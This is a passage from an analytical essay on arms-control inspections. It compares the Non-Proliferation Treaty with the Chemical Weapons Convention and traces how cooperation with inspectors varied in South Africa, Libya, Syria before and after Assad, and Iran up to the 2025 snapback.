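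### One unequal treaty and one nearly equal one

If states cooperate with agreed inspections because the duties are equal, the Non-Proliferation Treaty should struggle to secure cooperation, because it divides its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to pursue disarmament in good faith. All the others must forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five states in the first class are also the five with vetoes in the Security Council. Under voluntary agreements, they let the IAEA inspect civilian plants they have offered, so the agency limits its yearly conclusions about them to "selected facilities". Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive safeguards. The other eight were these five and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never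 joined the treaty.

The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same rules for all members, large or small. Every member must declare and destroy whatever chemical weapons it has, and any member can face a challenge inspection. Large powers have still claimed some exemptions. Chayes lists a right to refuse challenge inspections on national security grounds among the conditions on American ratification.

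The two regimes cover almost the same number of states. The chemical convention has 193 members, and 191 states have safeguards agreements. Both treaties let a member withdraw at about three months' notice, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no state has left the chemical convention. Nearly all governments have therefore joined and stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its formal inequality, though this may be because they were willing to stay anyway.

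India is a better test because it had to decide on both treaties. It rejected the nuclear one as discriminatory and joined the chemical one at the start. In 1997 it declared about a thousand tonnes of mustard agent that no inspector had found, although it had assured Pakistan in a 1992 joint declaration that it had no chemical weapons. It had destroyed the stock under OPCW inspection by 2009. Iraq almost never made such disclosures, and India's fits the view that equal terms make states more candid. It also fits a less generous reading, that India gave up a weapon of little military use and kept the one it valued. The treaties differ both in fairness and in what they require states to give up, so India's choice doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

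Chayes notes that Argentina and Brazil gave the same reason as India for staying out of the nuclear treaty. Both nevertheless joined it in the 1990s. Before joining, they set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each inspects the other's nuclear plants on equal terms, and then brought in the IAEA. This sequence suggests that an equal arrangement between neighbours made inspection easier to accept. But both countries had also returned to civilian rule and ended a long rivalry, which would have made them more willing to accept almost any inspection.

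Chayes thinks the treaty's inequality did little harm during the Cold War, when other states feared that the superpowers would use their weapons and the promise of reductions and eventual disarmament gave them hope. Since then, she argues, the discrimination has seemed less tolerable, especially with some nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. Tanner made a similar point about Versailles, where German disarmament was supposed to be a step towards everyone's. In both cases the unequal terms were promised to be temporary, and the grievance grew as the promise went unfulfilled.

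Today the inequality seems to affect how much more inspection states will accept, more than whether they accept it at all. Brazil still admits inspectors under its existing agreements, but it has declined to sign an Additional Protocol and says it will take on no further obligations until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. Egypt also has no protocol, and it has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, chiefly because Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chemical convention would treat Egypt and Israel alike, but Egypt is comparing the two countries' whole arsenals, which no single treaty can make equal.

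## South Africa, Libya and Syria: agreement with rising degrees of pressure

South Africa, Libya and Syria all agreed to inspections that required them to reveal hidden weapons, which routine inspections seldom do, but they would have faced very different consequences for refusing. Nobody was threatening to attack South Africa in 1993. Libya had been under sanctions for years, and the United States had just invaded Iraq. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid American air strikes. If consent itself produces cooperation, South Africa should have cooperated best because it agreed most freely.

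### South Africa's invitation

South Africa built its bombs while it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building them broke no treaty. The IAEA could inspect only three sites there, two at the Pelindaba nuclear centre near Pretoria and the Koeberg power station near Cape Town, and none of them was involved in the weapons work. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, took part in the IAEA's inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts seven nuclear explosive devices, which the government had secretly dismantled by 1991. Christine Wing and Fiona Simpson count six usable bombs in *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, which compares how the IAEA handled covert nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

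South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Foreign observers correctly guessed that the uranium came from a weapons programme, but the treaty did not oblige the government to say so, and the government kept quiet for two years. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear bombs but no longer had them. He invited the IAEA to check, though South Africa had no duty to show inspectors its old weapons sites.

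The invitation covered every place linked to the former programme, and other places case by case. According to Kelley, South Africa granted all the inspectors' requests, and its declarations about the weapons proved true as far as anyone could determine. The inspectors drove rental cars and picked their own hotels. Settling the weapons question took about 30 person-days in the field. Kelley, the only cleared weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff, did this work himself.

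The government set two limits in advance. Inspectors could not ask who had supplied the programme from abroad, because the answers might have led to prosecutions of people and companies still in South Africa. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs, because the country had only recently stopped fighting in Angola and did not want to expose its conventional forces. Kelley thinks these limits were reasonable and did not get in the way. He is right about the question he had to answer, but the first limit also protected people whom other inspectors would have liked to know about. In 2007 a South African court convicted Gerhard Wisser, a German businessman who had reportedly supplied the old programme, for his part in making enrichment equipment for Libya.

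A long inspection is not in itself a sign of obstruction. Verification in South Africa was slow despite goodwill on both sides. Within six months the IAEA understood what South Africa had dismantled and roughly how much uranium it had made. But it finished checking the country's initial report only in 1995, monitored certain machine tools until 2004, and first drew its broader conclusion in 2010, nineteen years after South Africa joined the treaty. Kelley attributes the delay to accounting, which required measuring the uranium in mixed waste drums and contaminated filters.

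South Africa had also done much of what ruined Iraq's credibility. It destroyed its weapons in secret, along with most of the records, before any inspector could see them. Yet outsiders forgave South Africa within months and suspected Iraq for twelve years. One reason is that South Africa confessed before anyone forced it to, then let inspectors talk to the people who had done the work. Another is that a uranium bomb needs a known amount of enriched uranium, so accountants can compare what the plants produced with what is left, whereas no similar calculation would have shown how much anthrax Iraq had poured away. Kelley adds that outside governments trusted South Africa, but his first lesson for future cases is still that a state should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it.

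De Klerk's invitation was free in the sense that nobody would have bombed or invaded South Africa if he had not made it, but his government had strong reasons to invite inspectors. Sanctions over apartheid had isolated the country, white rule was ending, and many historians think the outgoing leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to their successors. Kelley writes that the government saw openness as in the national interest. Because the government was free to refuse but also had an interest in cooperating, we cannot tell from this case whether free consent or self-interest produced the cooperation.

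### Libya's bargain

Libya had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975 and, like Iraq, hid its nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA inspectors it had agreed to. It bought centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's network. The Security Council had imposed sanctions in 1992 over the Lockerbie bombing, and American sanctions were older. In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan officials approached British intelligence, and nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States followed. That October the two governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

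Kelley thinks Libya gave up a failing programme because it saw what happened to Iraq. Martin Indyk, an American diplomat who took part in earlier secret talks, recalled that Libya had offered to surrender its unconventional weapons programmes in 1999, when no invasion of Iraq was expected. Both accounts may be right. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, wanted to end his country's isolation, and the invasion probably made him more willing to accept the terms.

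The nuclear work went quickly, without any Security Council resolution ordering it. The IAEA's director visited before the end of December. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment. In March a ship took most of the rest, and the IAEA's Board found that Libya had breached its safeguards agreement. But the Board reported the breach to the Security Council for information only and praised Libya's cooperation. By September 2008 the agency was treating Libya as a routine case.

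Libya also volunteered that it had a set of drawings and instructions for a bomb. Britain and the United States knew a good deal about its dealings with Khan, but according to Kelley the documents surprised everyone. Most IAEA inspectors would have learned how to build a weapon by looking at them, so member states agreed that two cleared inspectors from nuclear-armed countries would study them. Kelley recalls a wish for the inspections to be international, rather than the effort of one or two states hostile to Libya.

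Pressure affected the terms each state got more than the access it gave inspectors. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of uranium suitable for weapons, under ordinary safeguards. Libya could not keep even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Kelley points out that IAEA rules would have let Libya hold such material, but that outside governments made Libya give it up. Both states had agreed to inspections and cooperated with the nuclear inspectors, but they got unequal treatment because powerful governments trusted only South Africa.

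Libya was less candid about its chemical weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004, declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and within weeks crushed more than 3,000 empty bombs while OPCW inspectors watched. But it had destroyed only just over half of the agent by February 2011, when equipment failed and an uprising began. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi that year, the new authorities told the OPCW about a stock he had never declared. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and found more mustard agent and several hundred chemical munitions, mainly artillery shells.

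Libya had thus handed over bomb drawings while hiding shells, and nobody else had known about either. The undeclared stock was small, and careless record-keeping may explain some of it, though several hundred filled shells are hard to overlook. Washington and London cared most about the nuclear programme, but Libya was years away from a usable bomb, while the shells already worked.

### What Gaddafi's fate showed other governments

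In March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians from Gaddafi's troops. NATO aircraft bombed his forces for seven months, and in October rebels captured and killed him. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade.

The intervention had nothing to do with weapons inspections, and nobody accused Libya of breaking the bargain of 2003. Britain and the United States had not promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people or to tolerate whatever he did to them. This distinction would give little comfort to a ruler deciding whether to disarm, because he wants to know whether he will survive. Libya is an awkward case for Pauly's assurance dilemma, since the promise held for seven years and then failed for reasons that no negotiator in 2003 had discussed. A government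 can promise not to punish a state over its weapons, but it can hardly promise never to go to war with that state for another reason.

Keeping the programmes would probably not have saved Gaddafi. His centrifuges were years from producing enough uranium for a bomb, and an American or Israeli attack might have come first. The mustard shells he kept deterred nobody. His death is therefore a stronger argument for finishing a nuclear weapon than for keeping an unfinished programme or an old chemical stock.

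The argument also concerns giving up weapons, and it applies equally to both kinds of inspection. Saddam Hussein disarmed under an imposed regime and lost power anyway. If anything, the comparison favours agreeing, because Gaddafi got sanctions relief and seven years of normal relations, and Saddam got neither. But a government that expects to fall eventually may prefer to agree to inspections and hide some weapons as insurance, as Syria's government seems to have done two years after Gaddafi fell.

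### Syria's double obligation

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed about 1,400 people, by the American estimate. The United States prepared to bomb the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Russia, his ally, proposed that he give up his chemical weapons instead. Under pressure from both powers, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026), and the United States did not carry out the air strikes.

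The Security Council was not satisfied with a treaty signed in such circumstances. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria a much shorter timetable than the convention normally allows. The Security Council then unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which ordered Syria to comply with the OPCW's decision and to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any site and any person. Because Russia objected, the Council did not invoke Chapter VII, but the order still bound Syria under Article 25 of the Charter. The Council also said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria disobeyed, though that would have required another vote, which Russia could veto.

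The inspections in Syria were therefore both agreed and imposed. The OPCW and the UN disagreed about which of them should lead the mission. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, recalls arguing that it should lead because Syria was now a member and the OPCW had handled other members' stockpiles. The UN wanted to lead with the OPCW's support. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, settled the matter by proposing a joint mission whose coordinator would report to both organisations.

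At first the arrangement worked well. Syria disclosed 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which left the country in 2014, during a civil war, for other governments to destroy. The OPCW verified the destruction of the 27 declared production facilities. Assad gave up most of what he declared while American forces could still have carried out the threatened strikes.

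### What Assad's government kept back

Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and by their count raised 26 issues from 2014. Some involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared. Syria kept amending its account but resolved only seven of the 26. From 2021 it delayed the assessment team's visits for more than two years by refusing a visa to the team's lead technical expert. In *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, a decision of October 2025, the OPCW's Executive Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by Assad's government.

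Meanwhile, chemical attacks continued to kill people. A joint OPCW–UN investigation, created by the Security Council in 2015, blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It blamed Islamic State for two mustard attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the earlier findings in February 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate that November. The Council never imposed the measures it had threatened in Resolution 2118.

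The OPCW's members then gave the organisation a team to identify attackers. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, a legal commentary by Abdulghany, describes the team's first report, published in April 2020. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah twice in March 2017 and had hit the town's hospital with chlorine. Later reports attributed chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018 to government forces. The sarin mattered most for judging Syria's declaration, because chlorine has ordinary uses and any state may own it. A government that dropped sarin in 2017 had either kept some in 2014 or made more.

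In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any weapons it still had and settle the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted to suspend its rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office, a penalty no member had received before. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW votes suspend Syria's rights* reports a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and China, Iran and Russia were among those opposed. The suspension left Syria's obligations in place and did not change its conduct.

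Assad's declaration was less complete than the amount destroyed suggests. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals probably saved many lives, since the government could otherwise have used them in the war. But, as with Germany in the 1920s, the small part that Assad kept back mattered most, because it still gave him a working weapon. He had little reason to correct the declaration, since admitting to hidden sarin would have proved that he had broken the treaty and given prosecutors evidence about Khan Shaykhun.

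### Cooperation since December 2024

Rebel forces took Damascus in December 2024 and Assad fled to Russia. No new treaty followed. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026) states that all of Syria's obligations remain valid whatever its government, and that the decisions of September 2013, including Resolution 2118, still govern the elimination work. In February 2025 the new leaders told the OPCW's director-general that they recognised all of its mandates, including that of the team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks, and OPCW inspectors were in the country the next month.

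| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Inspectors visit a dozen sites in and around Damascus |
| October 2025 | The OPCW establishes a continuous presence in Syria |
| January–March 2026 | Syria hands over 37 boxes of documents; the presence is interrupted when inspectors leave because of the war with Iran |
| May 2026 | Inspectors find undeclared bombs, rockets and chemicals |
| June 2026 | Syria amends the declaration it inherited |
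| July 2026 | The Executive Council restores Syria's rights |
| August 2026 | Inspectors verify the destruction of 42 aerial bombs |

The May discoveries confirmed what inspectors had suspected for a decade. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Syrian teams working with the OPCW found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and hexamine, a stabiliser Assad's forces had used to make it. The munitions included the types used at Ghouta, Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah. In June Syria added to its declaration a production facility, two storage sites, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August it destroyed 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction in Syria the OPCW had verified since 2014.

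In addition to the 26 sites that Syria had declared, the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have played a part in its chemical weapons programme. By late May inspectors had visited just over twenty. Member states had made settling the open questions about Syria's declaration a condition for restoring its rights, but in November 2025 they voted to let the Executive Council take "any progress made" into account. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, when all nineteen questions were still open. Syria was thus rewarded for its attitude before it had met the formal test, which is close to the opposite of how the Security Council treated Iraq.

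By October 2026 Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents and was holding eighteen suspects, its foreign minister said (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). In a speech on 24 November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, cited "important progress" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). SANA, Syria's state news agency, reported that inspectors had found more equipment early that month, probably for making or using chemical weapons. Two days after the speech, Shatta (2026) reported for SANA, in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification.

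The new government's record has flaws. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported the site to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. The ministry responsible has been late with some reports. These look like the failures of capacity the Chayeses described, in a poor country with mined and bombed sites. Since Assad's fall, Israel has bombed suspected chemical weapons sites, which its foreign minister said was meant to keep the contents from reaching radicals. The bombing may have destroyed evidence along with weapons. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

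Russia reads the same events differently. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), its representative praised Damascus for cooperating but blamed the earlier deadlock on the OPCW's staff, who he said had dragged the matter out for over ten years to put pressure on Syria. He also doubted that the new finds came from Assad's government, because armed groups had held much of the country during the war and some of them had used chemical weapons. Islamic State did use mustard agent, but that hardly accounts for air-dropped bombs, since the rebels had no air force, or for the production facility that Syria has now declared. Russia was also Assad's main protector and had vetoed the investigation that blamed him. Still, the new government has its own reasons to blame everything on the man it overthrew, and few of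 the recent finds have been examined by a court.

### Willingness and the cost of candour

The four measures of cooperation give this picture.

| Measure | South Africa, from 1991 | Libya, 2003–11 | Syria under Assad, 2013–24 | Syria since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access given | Every request granted, within two agreed limits | Rapid and wide for nuclear work | Good for declared sites, then obstructed | Wide, apart from delays caused by war |
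| Completeness of declarations | Accurate, but two years late on the weapons | Full on nuclear work, incomplete on chemical | Large but seriously incomplete | Improving; 19 issues open in September 2026 |
| Duration of cooperation | Continuing | Until the uprising | Under a year of real progress | Under two years so far |
| Conduct when cooperation became costly | Protected suppliers and military secrets | Kept working shells | Kept and used sarin | Little tested |

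South Africa, which agreed most freely, cooperated best, and Syria, which agreed under the most pressure, cooperated worst, as one would expect if consent improves compliance. But Syria's record improved sharply in 2025 with no change in either the treaty or the Security Council's order, so the legal basis of the inspections cannot explain the improvement. Consent in the ordinary sense cannot explain it either, because Assad cheated on the treaty after signing it, and his former opponents are now carrying it out.

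This fits what Wing and Simpson found in their four nuclear cases. They conclude that technical capability never limited a mission's success and that the key factor was whether the inspected state was willing and eager to show that it was complying. Inspectors finished reasonably quickly in South Africa and Libya, where the state's interests broadly matched the mission's, but the work dragged on or stopped in Iraq and North Korea, where those interests diverged. They also observe that the importance of the task gives the inspected state power, because other governments are reluctant to abandon a mission that might still succeed. Assad had this advantage in 2014, when nobody could get the chemicals out of Syria without his cooperation.

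Observers usually infer a state's willingness from its cooperation, which makes it hard to use willingness to explain that cooperation. Syria is useful evidence because a change of government is visible whether or not inspectors get what they want. Libya in 2011 is a smaller example, where new rulers declared shells that Gaddafi had hidden. Pressure is also one cause of willingness. Gaddafi became willing partly because of the invasion of Iraq, and Kelley describes Iraq as having "completely reversed course" by 2003 to delay another invasion.

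Kelley gives more weight than Wing and Simpson to the inspectors' own powers and skills. He writes that verifying South Africa's bombs was beyond the IAEA's normal capability, and that the agency managed it because it happened to employ someone who knew how. In Iraq the inspectors had more rights than in any disarmament since Germany's in 1945, and they documented a whole weapons programme against the government's wishes. He warns that rights are hard to recover once inspectors give them away. The two accounts are compatible if a strong mandate matters most when the inspected state is unwilling. South Africa was willing, so inspectors needed almost no mandate there. Assad's Syria was unwilling, and although the mandate there was very strong on paper, inspectors lacked effective powers because Russia blocked the Security Council from enforcing it.

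The treaty still helped. Because Syria was still a member, inspectors could return within three months of Assad's fall without negotiating new terms, and they could start from their list of 26 issues. The convention could not make Assad honest, but Syria's obligations under it were still in force when a government that wanted to meet them took power.

The change of government altered Syria's incentives as well as its attitude. The new leaders have good reason to please the countries whose money and recognition they need, and telling the truth does them very little harm because every bomb they reveal incriminates Assad. "We are the victims, not the perpetrators", their ambassador told the Security Council. The same was true of Libya's new authorities in 2011 and of the Romanian government that invited a special inspection in 1992. De Klerk's government is the exception, since it admitted to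 a programme of its own, but he would not let inspectors ask about the suppliers who might have gone to prison.

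## Iran and North Korea: agreed inspections followed by Council demands

Iran and North Korea both agreed to nuclear inspections and then had disputes with the inspectors. The Security Council later ordered both to do more than any agreement they had signed required. Iran's obligations changed several times under the same Islamic Republic, whereas Syria's stayed the same through a change of government. Iran's record can therefore help show whether a government behaves differently when the legal source of inspection changes.

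Most of the dispute with Iran concerns enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs need about 90 per cent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to enrich under safeguards, but the same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material. The figures below are the IAEA's.

| Period | Legal source of inspection | Access | Enrichment |
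|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–2003 | Safeguards agreement | Declared sites only | Secret experiments |
| 2003–06 | Safeguards agreement, plus the Additional Protocol applied voluntarily | Wide, with some obstruction | Mostly suspended |
| 2006–13 | Safeguards agreement, plus Council orders | Regular at declared sites, little elsewhere | Over 10 tonnes of enriched uranium hexafluoride made, some at 20 per cent |
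| 2016–18 | Safeguards agreement, Additional Protocol and the 2015 deal | The widest Iran has given | At most 3.67 per cent and 300 kg of hexafluoride |
| 2018–21 | The same, without the United States | Still wide | Limits exceeded from July 2019 |
| 2021–25 | Safeguards agreement | Declared sites, with less monitoring | 9,875 kg of uranium by June 2025, of which 441 kg at 60 per cent |
| Since June 2025 | Safeguards agreement, plus Council orders that Iran disputes | Some undamaged sites in 2025, only Bushehr by mid-2026 | Unknown |

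### From the safeguards agreement to the Council, 1974–2013

Iran's safeguards agreement entered into force in May 1974. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Building the plant broke no rule, because Iran only had to tell the IAEA about a new plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors soon found that Iran had failed to report uranium it imported from China in 1991 and tests of centrifuges with uranium, and that it had secretly separated small amounts of plutonium in a Tehran laboratory. Like Iraq before 1991, Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors it had agreed to accept. The Security Council had not yet made any demand that could excuse the concealment.

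In October 2003, with American troops across the border in Iraq, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol. It signed in December and applied the protocol without ratifying it. It had also accepted a stricter notification rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors visited centrifuge workshops and in 2005 twice entered Parchin, a military complex. Iran sometimes obstructed them, and in 2004 it demolished a site in Tehran and removed the soil before they could take samples. Iran accepted these inspections under pressure, since the Europeans were in effect offering to keep its case away from the Security Council.

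The arrangement broke down after Iran resumed uranium conversion in August 2005 and enrichment work the following January. On 4 February 2006 the IAEA's Board voted to report Iran to the Council. Within days, before the Council had ordered anything, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

In Resolution 1696 of July 2006, the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. It added sanctions that December in Resolution 1737 and tightened them in further resolutions until 2010. The Council decided that Iran "shall" suspend enrichment and give the IAEA whatever access it requested to verify the suspension and settle open questions. But it only "called upon" Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol, much as it had "invited" Iraq to join the Biological Weapons Convention.

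Iran expanded enrichment throughout. It had about 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2007 and about 19,000 installed at its plants in late 2013. In 2010 it began enriching to 20 per cent. These details are known because IAEA inspectors were still there to count the centrifuges and weigh the enriched uranium. From the spring of 2007 Iran even let them visit Natanz unannounced, and the agency's quarterly reports repeatedly confirmed that Iran had not diverted any declared material.

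Iran was much less open about everything else. It barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, a month after the first sanctions, and said in March that it would no longer follow modified Code 3.1. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, days before Western leaders announced that they had found it. From 2012 it refused to let inspectors back into Parchin.

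### Iran's case against the Council's orders

Iran defended this mixture of cooperation and defiance on legal grounds. It said that it was bound by its treaty duties because it had accepted them, but that the Council's orders were unlawful. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which Iran argued included enrichment. The Europeans had acknowledged in November 2004 that Iran's suspension was voluntary, so Iran argued that ending it could not breach any obligation. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", and Iran took this to mean that only lawful decisions bind. It considered these decisions unlawful because nobody had shown that its programme threatened the peace. The Non-Aligned Movement partly agreed, in that it wanted the IAEA alone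 to handle the matter.

The reply is that Iran had consented to both sets of duties. As a founding member of the UN, it had accepted the duty to carry out Council decisions under Article 25 of the Charter a quarter of a century before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article 103 puts that duty above any right under another treaty. The Council decides for itself what threatens the peace, as Hurd explains, and it would have little power to command if each state could choose which decisions were lawful. Iran is right that the words "in accordance with the present Charter" must set some limit. But an order to suspend enrichment in a country that had concealed nuclear work for years does not obviously exceed that limit, especially after what the Council had ordered in Iraq. Iran's position is stronger on the Additional Protocol, because the Council never ordered Iran to ratify it. The IAEA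 nevertheless describes Iran's failure to apply the protocol as "contrary to" the Council's resolutions.

Iran's conduct between 2006 and 2013 broadly fits its legal argument. It kept admitting inspectors to declared plants, as its treaty required, but refused to stop enriching uranium, which only the Council required. It could also drop the Additional Protocol without breaking a binding commitment, because it had never ratified it.

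But the legal line mostly coincided with Iran's interests. Iran wanted to enrich. Admitting inspectors to Natanz gave away little, since the plant was no longer secret, and expelling them would have suggested that Iran was about to build a bomb. To tell principle from interest, we need cases where the treaty required something Iran did not want to give, and in those cases Iran usually failed to comply. It had agreed to modified Code 3.1, which would have required it to declare Fordow when it decided to build there, but it had stopped following the rule, which the IAEA holds a state cannot drop unilaterally. Later, the safeguards agreement obliged Iran to account for uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared locations, and Iran never gave an explanation that satisfied them. Its concealment before 2003 also breached the same agreement it now cited as the source of its real duties.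 The distinction therefore describes some of what Iran did, but there is little sign that it restrained the government when the treaty became inconvenient.

### The 2015 deal and the American withdrawal

By 2013 Iran's oil exports had fallen to about half their 2011 level, mostly because of American and European sanctions that went further than the UN's. That November Iran reached an interim agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent and gave inspectors daily access to Natanz and Fordow. In return it got some sanctions relief, and the six powers accepted that it would keep some enrichment under a final deal. Iran had thus conceded in negotiation part of what it had refused for seven years to do on the Council's orders, but it was negotiating in large part because of the sanctions that followed those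 orders.

In the final agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again and to let the IAEA monitor its uranium mills and centrifuge workshops. Unusually, it also agreed in advance that others could overrule it on particular inspections. If it refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the parties could require it to comply within 24 days. Five of the commission's eight members were enough to decide, so Russia, China and Iran together could not block a decision.

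The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. The resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ended the earlier resolutions once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the first steps. It was to expire ten years after the deal's formal adoption. The Council used binding language to restrict other states' dealings with Iran, such as arms sales, but Iran's own limits on enrichment remained what the parties called voluntary measures.

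The deal reversed the voting rule that had let any permanent member keep sanctions on Iraq. Under Resolution 2231, sanctions on Iran ended before others were fully satisfied, but if a party complained of serious non-performance, they would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so this procedure, known as snapback, let Western governments restore sanctions even if Russia and China objected.

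Access peaked in these years. The IAEA said its inspectors were spending about 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran. By comparison, they spent just over 14,000 worldwide in 2025, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. The withdrawal clearly illustrates Pauly's assurance dilemma. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and began to exceed them in July 2019, but it kept applying the Additional Protocol. In early 2020 it refused inspectors access to two places where they suspected past undeclared work. It agreed to let them in that August, and they took samples at the first site shortly afterwards, according to Crisis Group, a research organisation that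 follows armed conflicts.

In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments considered the head of Iran's past weapons work. Iran's parliament then ordered the government to cut back inspections unless sanctions eased. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. Two months later, after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear plants, but not the workshops that made centrifuges. Crisis Group reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned the Board in September 2021 that the lack of access to monitoring equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's continuity of knowledge, meaning its unbroken record of where material and equipment are. When the Board criticised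 Iran in June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

No Council order to suspend enrichment was in force during this period. Iran was reducing access it had agreed to give, because it was no longer getting what it had been promised in return.

### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because the country had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and the IAEA withdrew them all by the end of the month for their safety.

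Until then, inspectors had been able to follow Iran's declared uranium closely. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg, almost fifty times the limit in the 2015 deal. This included 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The agency has not been able to verify any of it since. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says that, by the agency's yardstick, the 60 per cent uranium would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

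On 25 June Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Al-Manar, relaying Iran's Mehr news agency, gives the vote as 221 of the 223 members present. The suspension would last until certain conditions were met, including respect for Iran's sovereignty, the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists, and its right to enrich uranium on its own soil. The IAEA could not have satisfied these conditions, because they depended on Israel and the United States. Grossi replied that a domestic law did not change Iran's duties under its treaty (UN News, 2025).

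Iran nonetheless resumed negotiations on access. On 9 September Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors would return to all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. But Britain, France and Germany had started the snapback process in late August, citing Iran's violations of the 2015 deal. Only four Council members voted to keep sanctions relief, and the resolutions of 2006 to 2010 took effect again on 28 September. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but suspend the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025).

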